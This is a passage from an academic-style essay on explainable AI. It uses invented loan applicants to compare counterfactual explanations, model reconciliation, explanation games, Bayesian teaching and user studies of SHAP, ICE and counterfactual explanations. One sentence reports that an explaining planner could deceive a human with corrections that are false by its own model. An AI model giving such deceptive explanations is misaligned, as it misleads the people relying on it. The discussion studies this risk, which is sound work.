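| Carla: income 40, temporary contract, no default | Income of 100 | It requires a permanent contract; it requires an income of 50 |
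| Finn: income 40, temporary contract, past default | None exists | It requires a permanent contract; it requires an income of 50; it requires no default |

Finn gains the most, because a correction to his model always exists, while no counterfactual could satisfy either condition for him. But he could get any of three equally short corrections, and each would leave him with the other two errors. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that minimal explanations aren't unique in general, and that users value formally equivalent ones differently.

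Carla's case shows a weakness in counting an explanation as complete once the output follows from the corrected model. If she is told only that the contract route requires a permanent contract, the refusal follows, but she can still think that a permanent job would be enough. She needs both a correction to her model, which ensures that she could have predicted the output, and a counterfactual, which identifies something that would have changed it.

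Telling Ben that the contract route requires a permanent contract leaves him with the true rule, just as the counterfactual did. If he has settled on the stricter rule that every borrower needs a permanent contract, his refusal follows from that rule too, so the shortest complete explanation is to tell him nothing. The bank can correct him only if it also wants him to predict the output for someone else, such as an applicant with an income of 100 and a temporary contract. Belle's definition then gives the right explanation, which adds that an income of 100 and no default are enough and removes the belief that every borrower needs a permanent contract.

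Correcting someone's understanding of the rule can also expose what a counterfactual hides. Suppose a bank approves men at a salary of 50 and women only at 100, and a woman thinks that 50 is enough. CM lets the bank mention only that she needs a higher salary. If the bank has to correct her model using the actual conditions of its rule, it must tell her that the lower limit applies only to men. It could avoid disclosing this if it were allowed to say that *she* needs 100.

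The planner therefore needs a separate requirement that its corrections be true, because the aim of making the plan look right doesn't guarantee this. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, the planner could deceive the human with explanations that are false according to its own model.

All these accounts also need an explicit model of what the explainee believes, which a counterfactual does not. The bank can check that a counterfactual is true by running its own model once, but it can't tell which belief Ada should give up unless it knows which beliefs she has. In the 2018 user study, the robot had this information because the researchers had given the commander her map. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, stress that outside such settings the robot has only an approximation of what the human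 believes. An explainer who gets her beliefs wrong may try to correct one she never had and leave the one that misled her. The basic method also assumes that she can work out the optimal plan as well as the robot can, though the 2021 paper shows how to relax this assumption.

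## Finding out what the explainee believes

When the bank refuses Ada, it has her application but no record of what she believed. Ben, Leo and Eve submitted the same application, and each was wrong or unsure about something different. The bank has to know which features the explainee overlooked to satisfy the incompleteness condition (CI), and which feature she is mistaken about to satisfy the mistake condition (CM).

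Asher and colleagues approach this problem from the explainee's side, asking how long she would need to get the right counterfactuals from a bank that is reluctant to provide them.

### A game against an unwilling explainer

Asher and colleagues' *explanation game* has two players, the explainee and an adversary who controls the model. A helpful explainer would form a view of what the explainee believes and choose an explanation to suit. Asher and colleagues think signalling games, which economists use to study communication, would fit that case. They study an unwilling explainer because a bank may have built a prejudice into its program and want to hide it.

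All the features in the game are yes-or-no, and a distance limit fixes how many of them an answer may change. The explainee is looking for a set of counterfactuals that resolves her confusion and also satisfies the bias condition (CB). Only the adversary can run the model. She moves first, and depending on the version of the game, she has some or all of these moves:

- She can accept a counterfactual that resolves at least part of her confusion.
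- She can ask for any change that the adversary hasn't offered yet.
- She can name the features she wants changed.
- She can challenge the adversary by claiming that certain facts about her should have been enough for the output she expected.

The adversary answers a request with a changed application and the model's output for it. He must answer a challenge with a change that completes or corrects the other player's claim. She wins when she has determined the whole set of counterfactuals, and the game also ends if she gives up.

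She can always win eventually, because the number of possible changes is finite. The results concern how long it takes. The last column of the table gives the longest possible search for one counterfactual when there are 20 features and an answer may change up to three of them.

| What the explainee may do | Claimed difficulty | Questions needed at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for something new | Exponential | 1,350 |
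| Name the change as well | Complete for polynomial local search | 20 if changing one feature is enough; 1,350 if three have to change together |
| State her belief as well | Linear in the number of counterfactuals she needs | 1 |

With 20 features, there are 20 ways to change one feature, 190 ways to change two and 1,140 ways to change three, for a total of 1,350. An adversary who only has to offer something new can go through all the unhelpful changes first. With 40 features, there would be 10,700 changes, about eight times as many. This growth is steep but not exponential, so the exponential result needs a distance limit that rises with the number of features. If there is no limit, each additional feature doubles the number of possible applications.

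Polynomial local search is a class of problems in which every candidate solution has a score and some neighbours that differ from it slightly. The task is to find a candidate that scores at least as well as all its neighbours. Each step is quick because we can compute scores and check neighbours efficiently, but the search may need an enormous number of steps. A problem is complete for the class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class, and nobody has found a fast method for any complete problem.

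Asher and colleagues only sketch the proofs, and I doubt that the sketch for local search works as it stands. It assigns the same cost to every change that doesn't help the explainee. A useless change surrounded by other useless changes then has no better neighbour, so it counts as a solution even though it explains nothing. The explainee also can't calculate these costs, because they depend on the counterfactuals she is trying to find.

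It is much clearer that naming the change can help. If changing one feature is enough, she can find it in at most 20 questions by trying the features one by one. But if three features have to change together and no smaller change has any effect, she can't tell from the answers whether she is getting closer.

### Ada's challenge

Suppose Ada tells the bank, "An income of 50 and a clean record should be enough." The bank has to complete this claim by telling her that they would have been enough with a permanent contract. Ada accepts this, so she has the counterfactual that CI requires after only one challenge.

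She didn't have to think of the contract herself. To name it in a request, she would have had to suspect that it mattered, and she was confused because she didn't suspect it. A challenge therefore suits someone with a false belief like hers. Someone like Ben, who knows what he doesn't know, is better served by naming a change. He has no view on whether the contract matters, so he has no claim to make, but he knows what to ask.

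A challenge can also separate people who had the same expectation. Leo, who thinks that 50 is the minimum on a temporary contract, might say that an income of 50 should be enough even on such a contract. The bank can't complete this claim, because no addition would lead to approval. It has to correct the income, so Leo learns that he would have got the loan with an income of 100. Finn, who has a past default, might say that an income of 40 should be enough. The bank can't complete that claim either, and every correction that leads to approval changes both his income and his default record. His challenge therefore gets him the joint counterfactual that neither CI nor CM provides.

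It works less well for Cleo, who believes that her savings account secures approval. If she says, "An income of 50 and a savings account should be enough," the bank can answer that they would have been enough with a permanent contract. This answer is true and adds the missing condition, but it leaves her thinking that borrowers need an account. The rules would have to require the bank to remove irrelevant features from a claim as well as add missing ones.

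The linear result also depends on the bank answering truthfully, which Asher and colleagues build into the rules. They acknowledge that a game with challenges resembles one in which the players cooperate. The result shows how much an explainee gains by stating her belief to someone who must answer honestly, but it gives her no protection against a bank that lies. A bank that approves men at 50 and women only at 100 could tell a woman that 50 is never enough for anyone, and she couldn't run the model to check. The expert in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case asked for other people's scores so that CK could make that kind of check.

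"Linear" refers only to the number of moves in the game, not to the bank's own work. The bank may have to search through many combinations of features to complete a claim. The number of moves can also be large, because the explainee may need a separate counterfactual for each independent way of reversing the decision.

Even the unwilling adversary in the game knows, by definition, which counterfactuals would resolve the explainee's confusion. A real bank often wouldn't know this, even if it wanted to help. Asher and colleagues recognise that practical methods will have to identify the confusion, but leave this to future work.

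### When the explainer misjudges the explainee

People constantly guess what others believe, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) shows its role through an example with three housemates, Mary, Bob and Tom. While Tom is away, Mary and Bob discover a hole in the roof. Tom comes home that night in the rain, and in the morning the floor is wet. Bob sleeps in a room without windows and doesn't know that it rained. Tom knows about the rain but not the hole. Mary therefore explains the wet floor to Bob by telling him that it rained, and to Tom by telling him about the hole.

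Each of them gets half of the story and supplies the other half himself. Shvo and colleagues also cite experiments by Slugoski and others in which people gave different explanations depending on what they thought the listener believed.

In their formal account, a statement explains a fact to someone if, after she revises her beliefs to include the statement, she believes the fact and her beliefs are still consistent. This adds the consistency requirement that Belle's definition lacked. Because the account uses revision, the statement may contradict what she believed before. In the formal version of the story, for example, Tom believes there is *no* hole, although in the story itself he simply doesn't know about it.

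We have to apply this definition, like Gärdenfors's, to what the explainee believed before she learned the fact. Ada already knows that the bank refused her, so if we applied it to her current beliefs, any statement consistent with them would count as an explanation.

Shvo and colleagues describe three errors that Mary might make about Bob. For each error, the table adds a similar example from the bank.

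| What Mary wrongly thinks | What she does | Effect on Bob | Similar error at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob believes there is no hole | Tells him about the rain and the hole | He hears something he already knew | It tells Ben that a default rules an applicant out |
| Bob knows about the rain but not the hole | Tells him only about the hole | He still can't explain the wet floor | It tells Leo that he would have got the loan with a permanent contract |
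| Bob already knows the floor is wet | Tells him nothing | He gets no explanation | It assumes that Ada expected the refusal and sends no reasons |

Mary's explanation fails if she overestimates what Bob knows, whereas underestimating it only makes the explanation a little longer. But saying too much is safe only with someone who is merely missing facts, like the operator of the Mars rover. If the bank gives Cleo a long and accurate list of its requirements, she may still think her account is a requirement the list left out.

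The explainer can also know what someone believes but wrongly predict how she will revise those beliefs. The bank might know that Ada believed 50 was enough and expect the refusal to convince her that contracts matter, when she instead concludes that the minimum is 60.

One advantage of using theory of mind is that the explainer doesn't have to wait for questions. In the account of Shvo and colleagues, she can look for things that she believes and thinks the other person denies, and then explain them. This could help the applicant who never asks about her refusal because she thinks that nobody with a temporary contract ever gets a loan, and so expected it. The bank would first have to suspect that the applicant holds this belief.

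Shvo and colleagues suggest that an explainer who is unsure what the explainee believes can ask her, learn a model of her from data, or choose an explanation that works for several sets of beliefs she might have.

### Learning from the explainee's feedback

*Providing personalized Explanations* (Luo, Studer and Dastani, 2023) describes an explainer who learns about the explainee during a conversation. Each explanation is a tree of statements, in which premises support conclusions that may support further conclusions. After hearing an explanation, the explainee answers yes or no to every statement in it. A yes to a premise at the start of the tree means she can justify it, and a yes to a conclusion means she understands the whole explanation leading up to it.

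The bank might tell Ada that the minimum income on a temporary contract is 100, that her contract is temporary, that her income is 50, and that it therefore refused her. She would say yes to the facts about her contract and income, but no to the minimum and no to the conclusion. The explainer interprets such answers as follows:

1. If she says yes to a conclusion, she accepts its premises and can follow the reasoning.
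2. If she says no to a conclusion but yes to all its premises, she can't follow the step between them.
3. If she says no to a conclusion and to one of its premises, the explainer learns nothing about the step.

The bank learns from Ada's answers that it has to justify the minimum of 100, but not whether she could follow the rest of the argument if she accepted that minimum.

The explainer then rules out every explanation that contains something he now knows she can't justify. From the rest, he chooses the one with the fewest statements and steps he is unsure about, breaking ties by choosing the one with the fewest steps. He can support the statement she rejected or return to her original question and explain the output differently, so he doesn't pursue a long series of side questions when a simpler explanation is available.

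Luo and colleagues prove that the conversation ends with the explainee justifying the original claim, as long as the explainer is aware of at least one explanation that she understands. There are finitely many explanations, and truthful feedback never makes the explainer discard one that would work, so he eventually reaches one that does.

This guarantee covers incomplete understanding but not false beliefs. In the logic that Luo and colleagues use, whatever an agent believes is true, and their proof uses this assumption to ensure that feedback is truthful. Ada's belief that 50 is always enough therefore can't occur in their model. Explanations only add to the beliefs that an explainee can justify, and she never has to give one up. When Ada says no to the minimum of 100, the explainer treats her like Ben, who has never been told about it. The explainer may then keep giving her support for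 the minimum without ever addressing the belief that makes her reject it.

People can also sincerely say they understand and be wrong. Eve, who ignores the contract and concludes from the refusal that the minimum is 60, may feel that she fully understands the refusal.

Asking for predictions would be more informative. The bank could tell Ada, Ben and Leo apart by asking each of them two questions: what the model would decide for an applicant with a permanent contract, no default and an income of 50, and what it would decide if the income were 45. The bank could then give each of them a different answer, but they would have to answer both questions before it answered theirs.

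### Bayesian teaching

If the bank has some idea of what an explainee believes, it still has to decide what to tell her. Bayesian teaching treats this as a teacher's choice of what to show a learner. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose it as a general framework for explanation methods. If t is what the learner should come to believe and e is a possible explanation, the teacher chooses e with probability

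> P_T(e given t) = P_L(t given e) × P(e) ÷ the sum of P_L(t given e') × P(e') over all available explanations e'

P_L is the teacher's model of the learner, and P_L(t given e) is the probability that the learner would assign to t after hearing e. P(e) is the teacher's initial preference among explanations, which can favour simple ones. The sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. A good teacher therefore tends to choose the explanation most likely to lead this particular learner to the truth.

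For example, suppose the bank wants an applicant to learn the true rule and initially has no preference among three statements it could make. After the refusal, Ben is left with the true rule and the rule with a minimum of 60, and he finds them equally likely. Suppose Leo is now unsure whether the minimum is 40 or 50 with a permanent contract, and whether it is 60 or 100 with a temporary one. He finds the four combinations equally likely, and the true minimums are 50 and 100, respectively.

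| What the bank could say | Ben's probability for the true rule | Chance of choosing it for Ben | Leo's probability for the true rule | Chance of choosing it for Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a permanent contract, you would have got the loan | 1 | 40% | 1/4 | 25% |
| With an income of 100, you would have got the loan | 1/2 | 20% | 1/4 | 25% |
| Even with an income of 60, you would not have got the loan | 1 | 40% | 1/2 | 50% |

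The counterfactual about the contract gives Ben all the information he needs but doesn't give Leo any. If the bank doesn't know which of them it is talking to, the even-if statement is the safest choice, because no other statement on the list would help either man more.

The formula is harder to apply to Ada, for the same reason as Gärdenfors's definition. If she was certain that 50 was enough, she gives the true rule a probability of 0 whatever the bank says, and the formula requires dividing zero by zero. If she was only nearly certain, and gave the true rule and the minimum of 60 the same small probability, the refusal would leave only those two possibilities, and the bank could treat her like Ben.

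Yang and colleagues argue that every explanation method contains a model of the learner, even if its designers never stated one, and that an inaccurate model leads to confusing explanations. They suggest checking the model by testing whether it predicts which explanations will mislead people as well as which will help. When the model is uncertain, they prefer choosing explanations at random with the probabilities above, because a teacher who always chooses the highest-scoring explanation may repeat the same mistake. Their basic version assumes that the learner only listens, so it can't account for Ada's challenge, although they say it could be extended to learners who ask questions.

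*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the method with ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images. Participants saw an image and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which label the network had chosen. One group of 66 people also saw four example images that the method selected, along with maps highlighting the parts of each image that mattered most. A control group of 76 people saw no explanations.

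The network was wrong in two thirds of the trials. This made it possible to detect what the researchers call belief projection, which is assuming that the network classifies an image as you would. Someone who recognised every image and always projected would predict the network's answer correctly only in the third of trials where the network was right.

| Share of predictions that were right | Without explanations | With explanations |
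|---|---|---|
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Trials where the network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Trials where the network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Without explanations, participants did about as well as if they had guessed at random, but the pattern of their mistakes shows that they mostly expected the network to be right. The explanations made them better at predicting its errors and somewhat worse at predicting its correct answers.

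The overall gain depends on how often the network was wrong in this experiment. If the rates in the table stayed the same for a network that was right nine times out of ten, explanations would lower the share of correct predictions from about 80% to 75%. They would raise it only if the network was wrong in more than about 36% of cases. An auditor looking for errors might still accept a lower overall share in exchange for more correct predictions when the network is wrong.

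This comparison can't show whether choosing the examples with a learner in mind helped, because the control group saw no examples. In a second study, though, participants preferred the examples the method rated as helpful. Yang and colleagues also found that which explanations helped depended on what people already knew. The highlighted maps helped them notice errors in familiar categories, while the example images helped them predict correct answers in unfamiliar ones.

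This experiment used the same learner, a modified version of ResNet-50, for every participant. There was no need to find out what each person believed, because most participants shared the tendency to project their own judgement. A bank can't count on its applicants sharing a tendency like this. Ada and Leo both expected approval, and using a single model of the typical applicant would give them both the same explanation.

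## Experiments on what people take from explanations

Ada and the other applicants are invented, so we decide what they believe. Researchers have to ask real people what they conclude from an explanation, and people often conclude more than the explanation supports.

### Answering when the explanation gives no answer

If we asked Ben and Ada what the model would return with a permanent contract, only Ben would say he couldn't tell. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* describes a similar test with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They saw explanations of a model that used seven measurements, such as glucose level, to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. After each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of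 them.

Everyone saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and patient:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction would change as two of the measurements varied
- a counterfactual, which gave new values for two measurements that would have led to a prediction of low risk
- the model itself, which was either a decision tree or a formula

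The researchers chose simple models so that they could be sure every explanation was correct.

When the explanation gave enough information to judge the statement, 85% of participants judged it correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. Participants did worse when the explanation didn't give enough information. In those cases they did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% recognised that it didn't show how important the two measurements were.

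Ada could make the same mistake. If the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with a permanent contract, she might conclude that the contract matters most and defaults matter little. But a past default is the only thing an applicant can't make up for. The counterfactual doesn't mention it because she has never defaulted.

People who read too much into the bar chart or the model itself were more confident in their answers than people who recognised that they couldn't tell. For the other two explanations, the difference in confidence was not significant. A confident misreader has no reason to ask another question, unlike someone who knows she has a gap.

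The researchers conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand, but the evidence for this is rather weak. The map and the bar chart were easier to understand than the counterfactual, and people over-interpreted them more. But the model itself was about as hard to understand as the counterfactual, and people over-interpreted it about as often as the two easy explanations. Each explanation also came with its own statements, so their wording may account for some of the differences. Participants who understood more of what the explanations stated were also no worse at recognising what the explanations left open.

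No group judged the statements without seeing an explanation. Someone who already believes that glucose matters most in diabetes may call a statement about its importance true because of that belief. The study therefore shows that people overlook the limits of explanations, but not that the explanations caused their false beliefs.

### When the right explanation leaves the mistake in place

The interviews in *Explanation Navigator*, a study from September 2026, show how people reach such conclusions. The nine participants had no training in machine learning, and all had applied for a credit card. They looked at a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit, and at an applicant called Alex, who had a score of 31.

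The researchers gave participants three explanations of the score, one at a time. One used SHAP to show how much each feature had contributed to the score. Another, a counterfactual, listed the smallest changes that would have raised the score to the desired level. The third was a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which plot how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, participants said which three features had affected the score most, whether a given feature had raised or lowered it, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to get a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

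All nine participants understood from the counterfactual that Alex would have to make the suggested changes together. But seven also used it to rank the features by importance. Four inferred that if a feature had to increase, its current value must have lowered the score.

The ICE curves misled all nine participants in two ways. They ranked the features by the shape of the curves, and they assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. A curve, like a counterfactual, may hold for only one applicant. The decision would change at an income of 100 on Ada's curve, but at 50 on the curve of someone who differs from her only in having a permanent contract.

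Next, the researchers showed all three explanations together, so the answer to every question was somewhere on the screen. One participant, who had ranked the features by their ICE curves, thought the SHAP scores seemed to match that ranking and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP scores and kept using the curves for everything.

Finally, participants put their own questions to a chatbot, which chose a suitable explanation for each answer. One participant read about the SHAP scores and still thought that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. This is the paper's only example of someone who kept reading a counterfactual as a ranking after seeing the right explanation, but its table doesn't list this person among the seven who had ranked features that way. Other mistakes also persisted after a better explanation,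 but the examples all come from the same nine people.

The researchers' diagnosis is still plausible. The new explanation included the information participants had asked for, but nothing in it showed them that they had misread the old one. They could accept all of it without giving up a belief, just as Cleo could accept the counterfactual about her contract and keep her belief about her savings account.

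### Refuting the mistake as well as replacing it

Education researchers have studied a similar problem in students who keep a misconception after learning the correct account. One remedy is a refutation text, which states the misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct alternative. According to research summarised in *Explanation Navigator*, such texts can change people's minds more effectively than correct information alone. The paper also cites Rich and colleagues, who found that people revised misconceptions more successfully when the refutation came with a supporting explanation than when they only learned that they were wrong.

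A refutation for Cleo might read, "You may think your savings account counts in your favour, but the model doesn't use it. It refused you because an income of 50 qualifies only with a permanent contract." The counterfactual about her contract conveys only part of the refutation's last sentence.

The researchers built a chatbot that works in a similar way. It keeps a description of what each explanation can and can't show. When a user asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, the chatbot explains why and shows her one that can. For example, if she is looking at an ICE curve and asks which feature matters most, the chatbot explains that the curve shows the effect of changing one feature, not how much that feature contributed to the present score, and then gives her the SHAP scores.

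An online experiment tested the chatbot with 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or ICE curves. A third saw the explanation with a short note on what it showed. Another third could also question a version of the chatbot that explained the limits of the current explanation but didn't offer another one. The rest used the full chatbot. Both chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants.

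Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of these six that people answered correctly.

| Explanation | Explanation and note only | Chatbot that explained the limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

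Explaining the limits helped, and adding a suitable explanation helped further, but people who used the full chatbot still got more than a third of these questions wrong.

One might suspect that the chatbot had only taught people to answer "cannot tell" more often. But they would then have done worse on the four questions that the explanation did answer. Instead, the full chatbot raised the share of correct answers to those questions by about 13 percentage points for both kinds of explanation. (The paper's overall scores for SHAP don't match its scores for the two kinds of question. With the full chatbot, the separate scores imply about 72% overall, but the paper gives 76%, so at least one figure must be wrong.)

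No group in the experiment received the suitable second explanation without being told that the first couldn't answer the question. That comparison would matter most for the difference between gaps and false beliefs. The researchers left it out because they thought the interviews had already shown that the second explanation alone didn't work reliably. So the online results show that a refutation works better with a replacement, but they don't show that the replacement needs the refutation.

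The researchers also didn't test what people believed before they used the chatbot. Some participants may have given up a mistaken reading, while others may have filled a gap in their understanding by learning the limits of the explanation before they formed a reading.

The online study didn't include counterfactuals, but its results for ICE curves probably apply to them to some extent, because an ICE curve amounts to a series of counterfactuals and even-if statements about one feature.

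People who used the limited chatbot rated the SHAP scores as less detailed than did people who saw only the explanation and the note, although the scores were equally detailed in both groups. The researchers suggest that hearing about the limits made people more aware of what was missing. If so, the refutation turned a false belief into a gap in their understanding that they knew about, and the full chatbot then filled that gap.

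### Explanations that are partly wrong

In both studies, people drew false conclusions from explanations that the researchers regarded as sound. Explanation methods can also be wrong about the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how correct an explanation was to test how much such errors matter.

Baer and colleagues showed irregular curves to 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. There was no real AI. The researchers had added a peak to every curve in class A and a valley to every curve in class B, at a random place and about as large as the curve's other ups and downs. A coloured band showed which part of the curve had supposedly decided the classification. It didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so participants had to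 work that out during 20 practice rounds, after each of which they were told the right answer. They then made 20 predictions without feedback.

In one group, the band fully covered the peak or valley. In the other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the band so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. They then asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used.

| Part of the band in the right place | Participants | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern | Described a wrong pattern | Described no pattern |
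|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give 50%. Predictions were clearly worse at 70% than at 85% or 100%, but hardly changed between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with both no drop and a drop of almost 15 percentage points.

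With fully correct explanations, some people predicted very well and others did little better than guessing, a difference the averages don't show. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than three quarters of the predictions right. The errors therefore reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Baer and colleagues say they can't tell why people did so badly at 70% and 55%. The explanation may have contained no usable information, or it may have drawn attention to the wrong part of the curve. These possibilities roughly correspond to a gap in understanding and a false belief, and people's predictions alone don't distinguish them. Someone who is sure that the AI follows the general trend of the curve would be right about half the time, as would someone guessing.

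In every group, far more people described a wrong pattern than described none, which suggests that false beliefs were more common than gaps people were aware of. But people were asked for a pattern, which may have encouraged them to present guesses as beliefs. Wrong patterns were also common when the explanation was fully correct, so errors in the explanation can't account for most of them.

Some participants predicted well without describing the rule correctly. In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Twelve of them described the right rule, nine described a wrong one and two described none. The other eleven may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, which would be understandable with such abstract curves. Or they may have predicted correctly from a false belief, like the applicant who expects her own refusal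 because she thinks nobody with a temporary contract ever gets a loan.

An explanation can be correct and still cover very little of the model. In *Too much, too little, or just right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) compared the effects of soundness (how true an explanation is to the system) and completeness (how much of the system it covers). Their findings suggest that completeness matters more for the accuracy of people's mental models. Certain kinds of additional information helped, and also made people think the explanations were more worth their attention.

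This fits how people misread counterfactuals, which were true but left out what people wanted to know. But the most complete explanation isn't necessarily the best. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people who saw the whole model judged only half of the statements about it correctly, even though the model contained everything they needed.

### True of the model but not of the world

A counterfactual can also be true of a model and still leave someone with a false belief about what the model predicts. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise a friend called Tom, who wants a higher salary. An AI system predicts that he earns less than £30,000. One explanation of this prediction was that if Tom had rented a penthouse apartment, the system would have predicted at least £30,000.

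This could well be true of a system that has learned that people in penthouses tend to earn more. But renting a penthouse would change the system's prediction without raising Tom's salary.

For Ada the difference is less obvious, because the output she cares about is the bank's decision. If she finds a permanent job and the bank hasn't changed its model, she will get the loan. She would make the mistake Tešić and Hahn describe if she also concluded that a permanent contract would make her better at repaying the loan.

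In the first experiment, 93 people considered nine factors, including education, hours of sleep, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse. One group heard nothing about an AI system. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a low salary for Tom. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each factor. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

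People who saw the counterfactuals recommended the factors more strongly than either other group did. But they didn't expect a significantly stronger link between the factors and high salaries than people who knew only the prediction did. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the counterfactuals changed people's beliefs about what would cause a higher salary, not just about what was correlated with one.

The effect was small and probably less certain than the reported significance suggests. The effect size of 0.03 follows from the test result only if the calculation treated each person's nine answers as separate observations, 837 in all. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so counting them separately makes a difference between groups look more reliable than it is. The second experiment, with 271 people, found the same difference, which makes the effect more credible.

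That experiment also tested the effect of warning half of the participants in each group that a factor can be correlated with a higher salary without causing it. Warned participants whose group had heard about the AI system also read that such systems learn correlations, and those who saw counterfactuals read that the explanations were about these correlations. Among people who saw counterfactuals, those who read the warning recommended the factors less strongly than those who didn't, and not significantly more strongly than people who had seen only the prediction.

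Tešić and Hahn present the warning as a way to correct the effect, but people read it before they saw the counterfactuals and were reminded of it before each set of questions. The warning may have kept them from forming a false belief, which is easier than getting them to give one up. To test correction, the study would have had to show the counterfactuals first, measure what people believed, and then give the warning.

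The warning may also have been too general. Recommendations were lower for almost all the factors, and some factors, such as an advanced degree, may really lead to a higher salary. A refutation that named the mistaken belief, such as that renting a penthouse raises someone's pay, would be less likely to weaken true beliefs as well.

### Thinking that one understands

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand the workings of complex things. In the original experiments, people rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it.

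Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people who used SHAP scores. Participants acted as private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of the borrower's risk of default. Colours showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could also load more requests, or invent one and see what the model predicted for it. Forty people did this in a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online alone.

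They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. The table gives the average ratings.

| When they rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
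| After seeing how they had done | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the people with a moderator and 72% of those online rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. Those with a moderator had answered an average of 2.85 of the eight prediction questions correctly, and those online 2.66. Both averages were above the 1.86 expected from guessing, so people had learned something from the explanations, but less than they thought.

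Making predictions didn't lower their ratings. The online group's average fell significantly only after they had seen the model's answers next to their own. So although the bank can discover Eve's mistake by asking her what the model would decide for other applicants, answering won't make her aware of it unless the bank also tells her where she was wrong.

Writing an explanation lowered the ratings of people with a moderator, but did not significantly lower those of people online. Participants with a moderator also spent longer on the explanation, almost 11 minutes on average compared with less than 7 for those online. They may have found gaps because they looked harder for them.

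The study can't show whether people had gaps in their understanding or false beliefs, since either would lead to wrong predictions. It also can't show that SHAP scores create a stronger illusion of understanding than other explanations, because everyone saw the same kind. The online group already rated their own understanding at 4.33 on average before seeing any explanation.

### Whether gaps and false beliefs need different answers

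These experiments give fairly good evidence that people often have a false belief where one might expect only a gap in their understanding. Many people answered questions that the explanation left open, even though they could have said they couldn't tell.

The evidence that false beliefs need a different kind of answer is weaker. In the interviews, some people kept a mistaken reading after seeing the right information, but there were only nine participants. Research on refutation texts also supports this, though it mostly concerns students learning school subjects rather than people interpreting models. The online study of the chatbot is consistent with both, but it had no group that received only the right explanation, so it can't show that the refutation was necessary.

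A direct test would start by asking people what they believe about a feature. Some would have no view, like Ben, and others would have a wrong one, like Eve. Everyone would then get the correct information, and half of each group would also get a refutation of the wrong view. If the two kinds of confusion need different answers, the refutation should help people like Eve much more than people like Ben. If it helps both groups equally, the explainer doesn't need to know which kind of confusion a person has.

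Asher and colleagues' account also starts from someone who is surprised by an output, but most participants in these experiments received an output and an explanation together and had no reason to expect a particular output. Chromik and colleagues' study came closer to that situation at the end, when people who had committed to predictions saw the model's different answers with SHAP scores for each. The study then ended with one more rating and a short questionnaire, so we don't know whether those explanations would have improved people's next predictions.

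None of these experiments tests the incompleteness condition (CI) against the mistake condition (CM), but the example of Ada and Leo suggests one that could. Both expect approval for the same application, but Ada has overlooked the contract, while Leo is wrong about the income that the bank requires on a temporary contract. Researchers could teach one group of participants Ada's beliefs and another group Leo's, then tell everyone about the refusal. Half of each group would then get the counterfactual about the contract, and the other half would get the one about income.

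They would then ask about two new applicants, both with an income of 60 and no default. The model approves the applicant with a permanent contract and refuses the one with a temporary contract. The table shows the mistakes we would expect if the conditions identify the right counterfactual for each group.

| Participants' beliefs | Told that a permanent contract would have been enough | Told that an income of 100 would have been enough |
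|---|---|---|
| Ada's | Probably none | Predict a refusal for the applicant with a permanent contract, because they now think everyone needs 100 |
| Leo's | May predict approval for the applicant with a temporary contract, because they know only that 50 is too low | Probably none |

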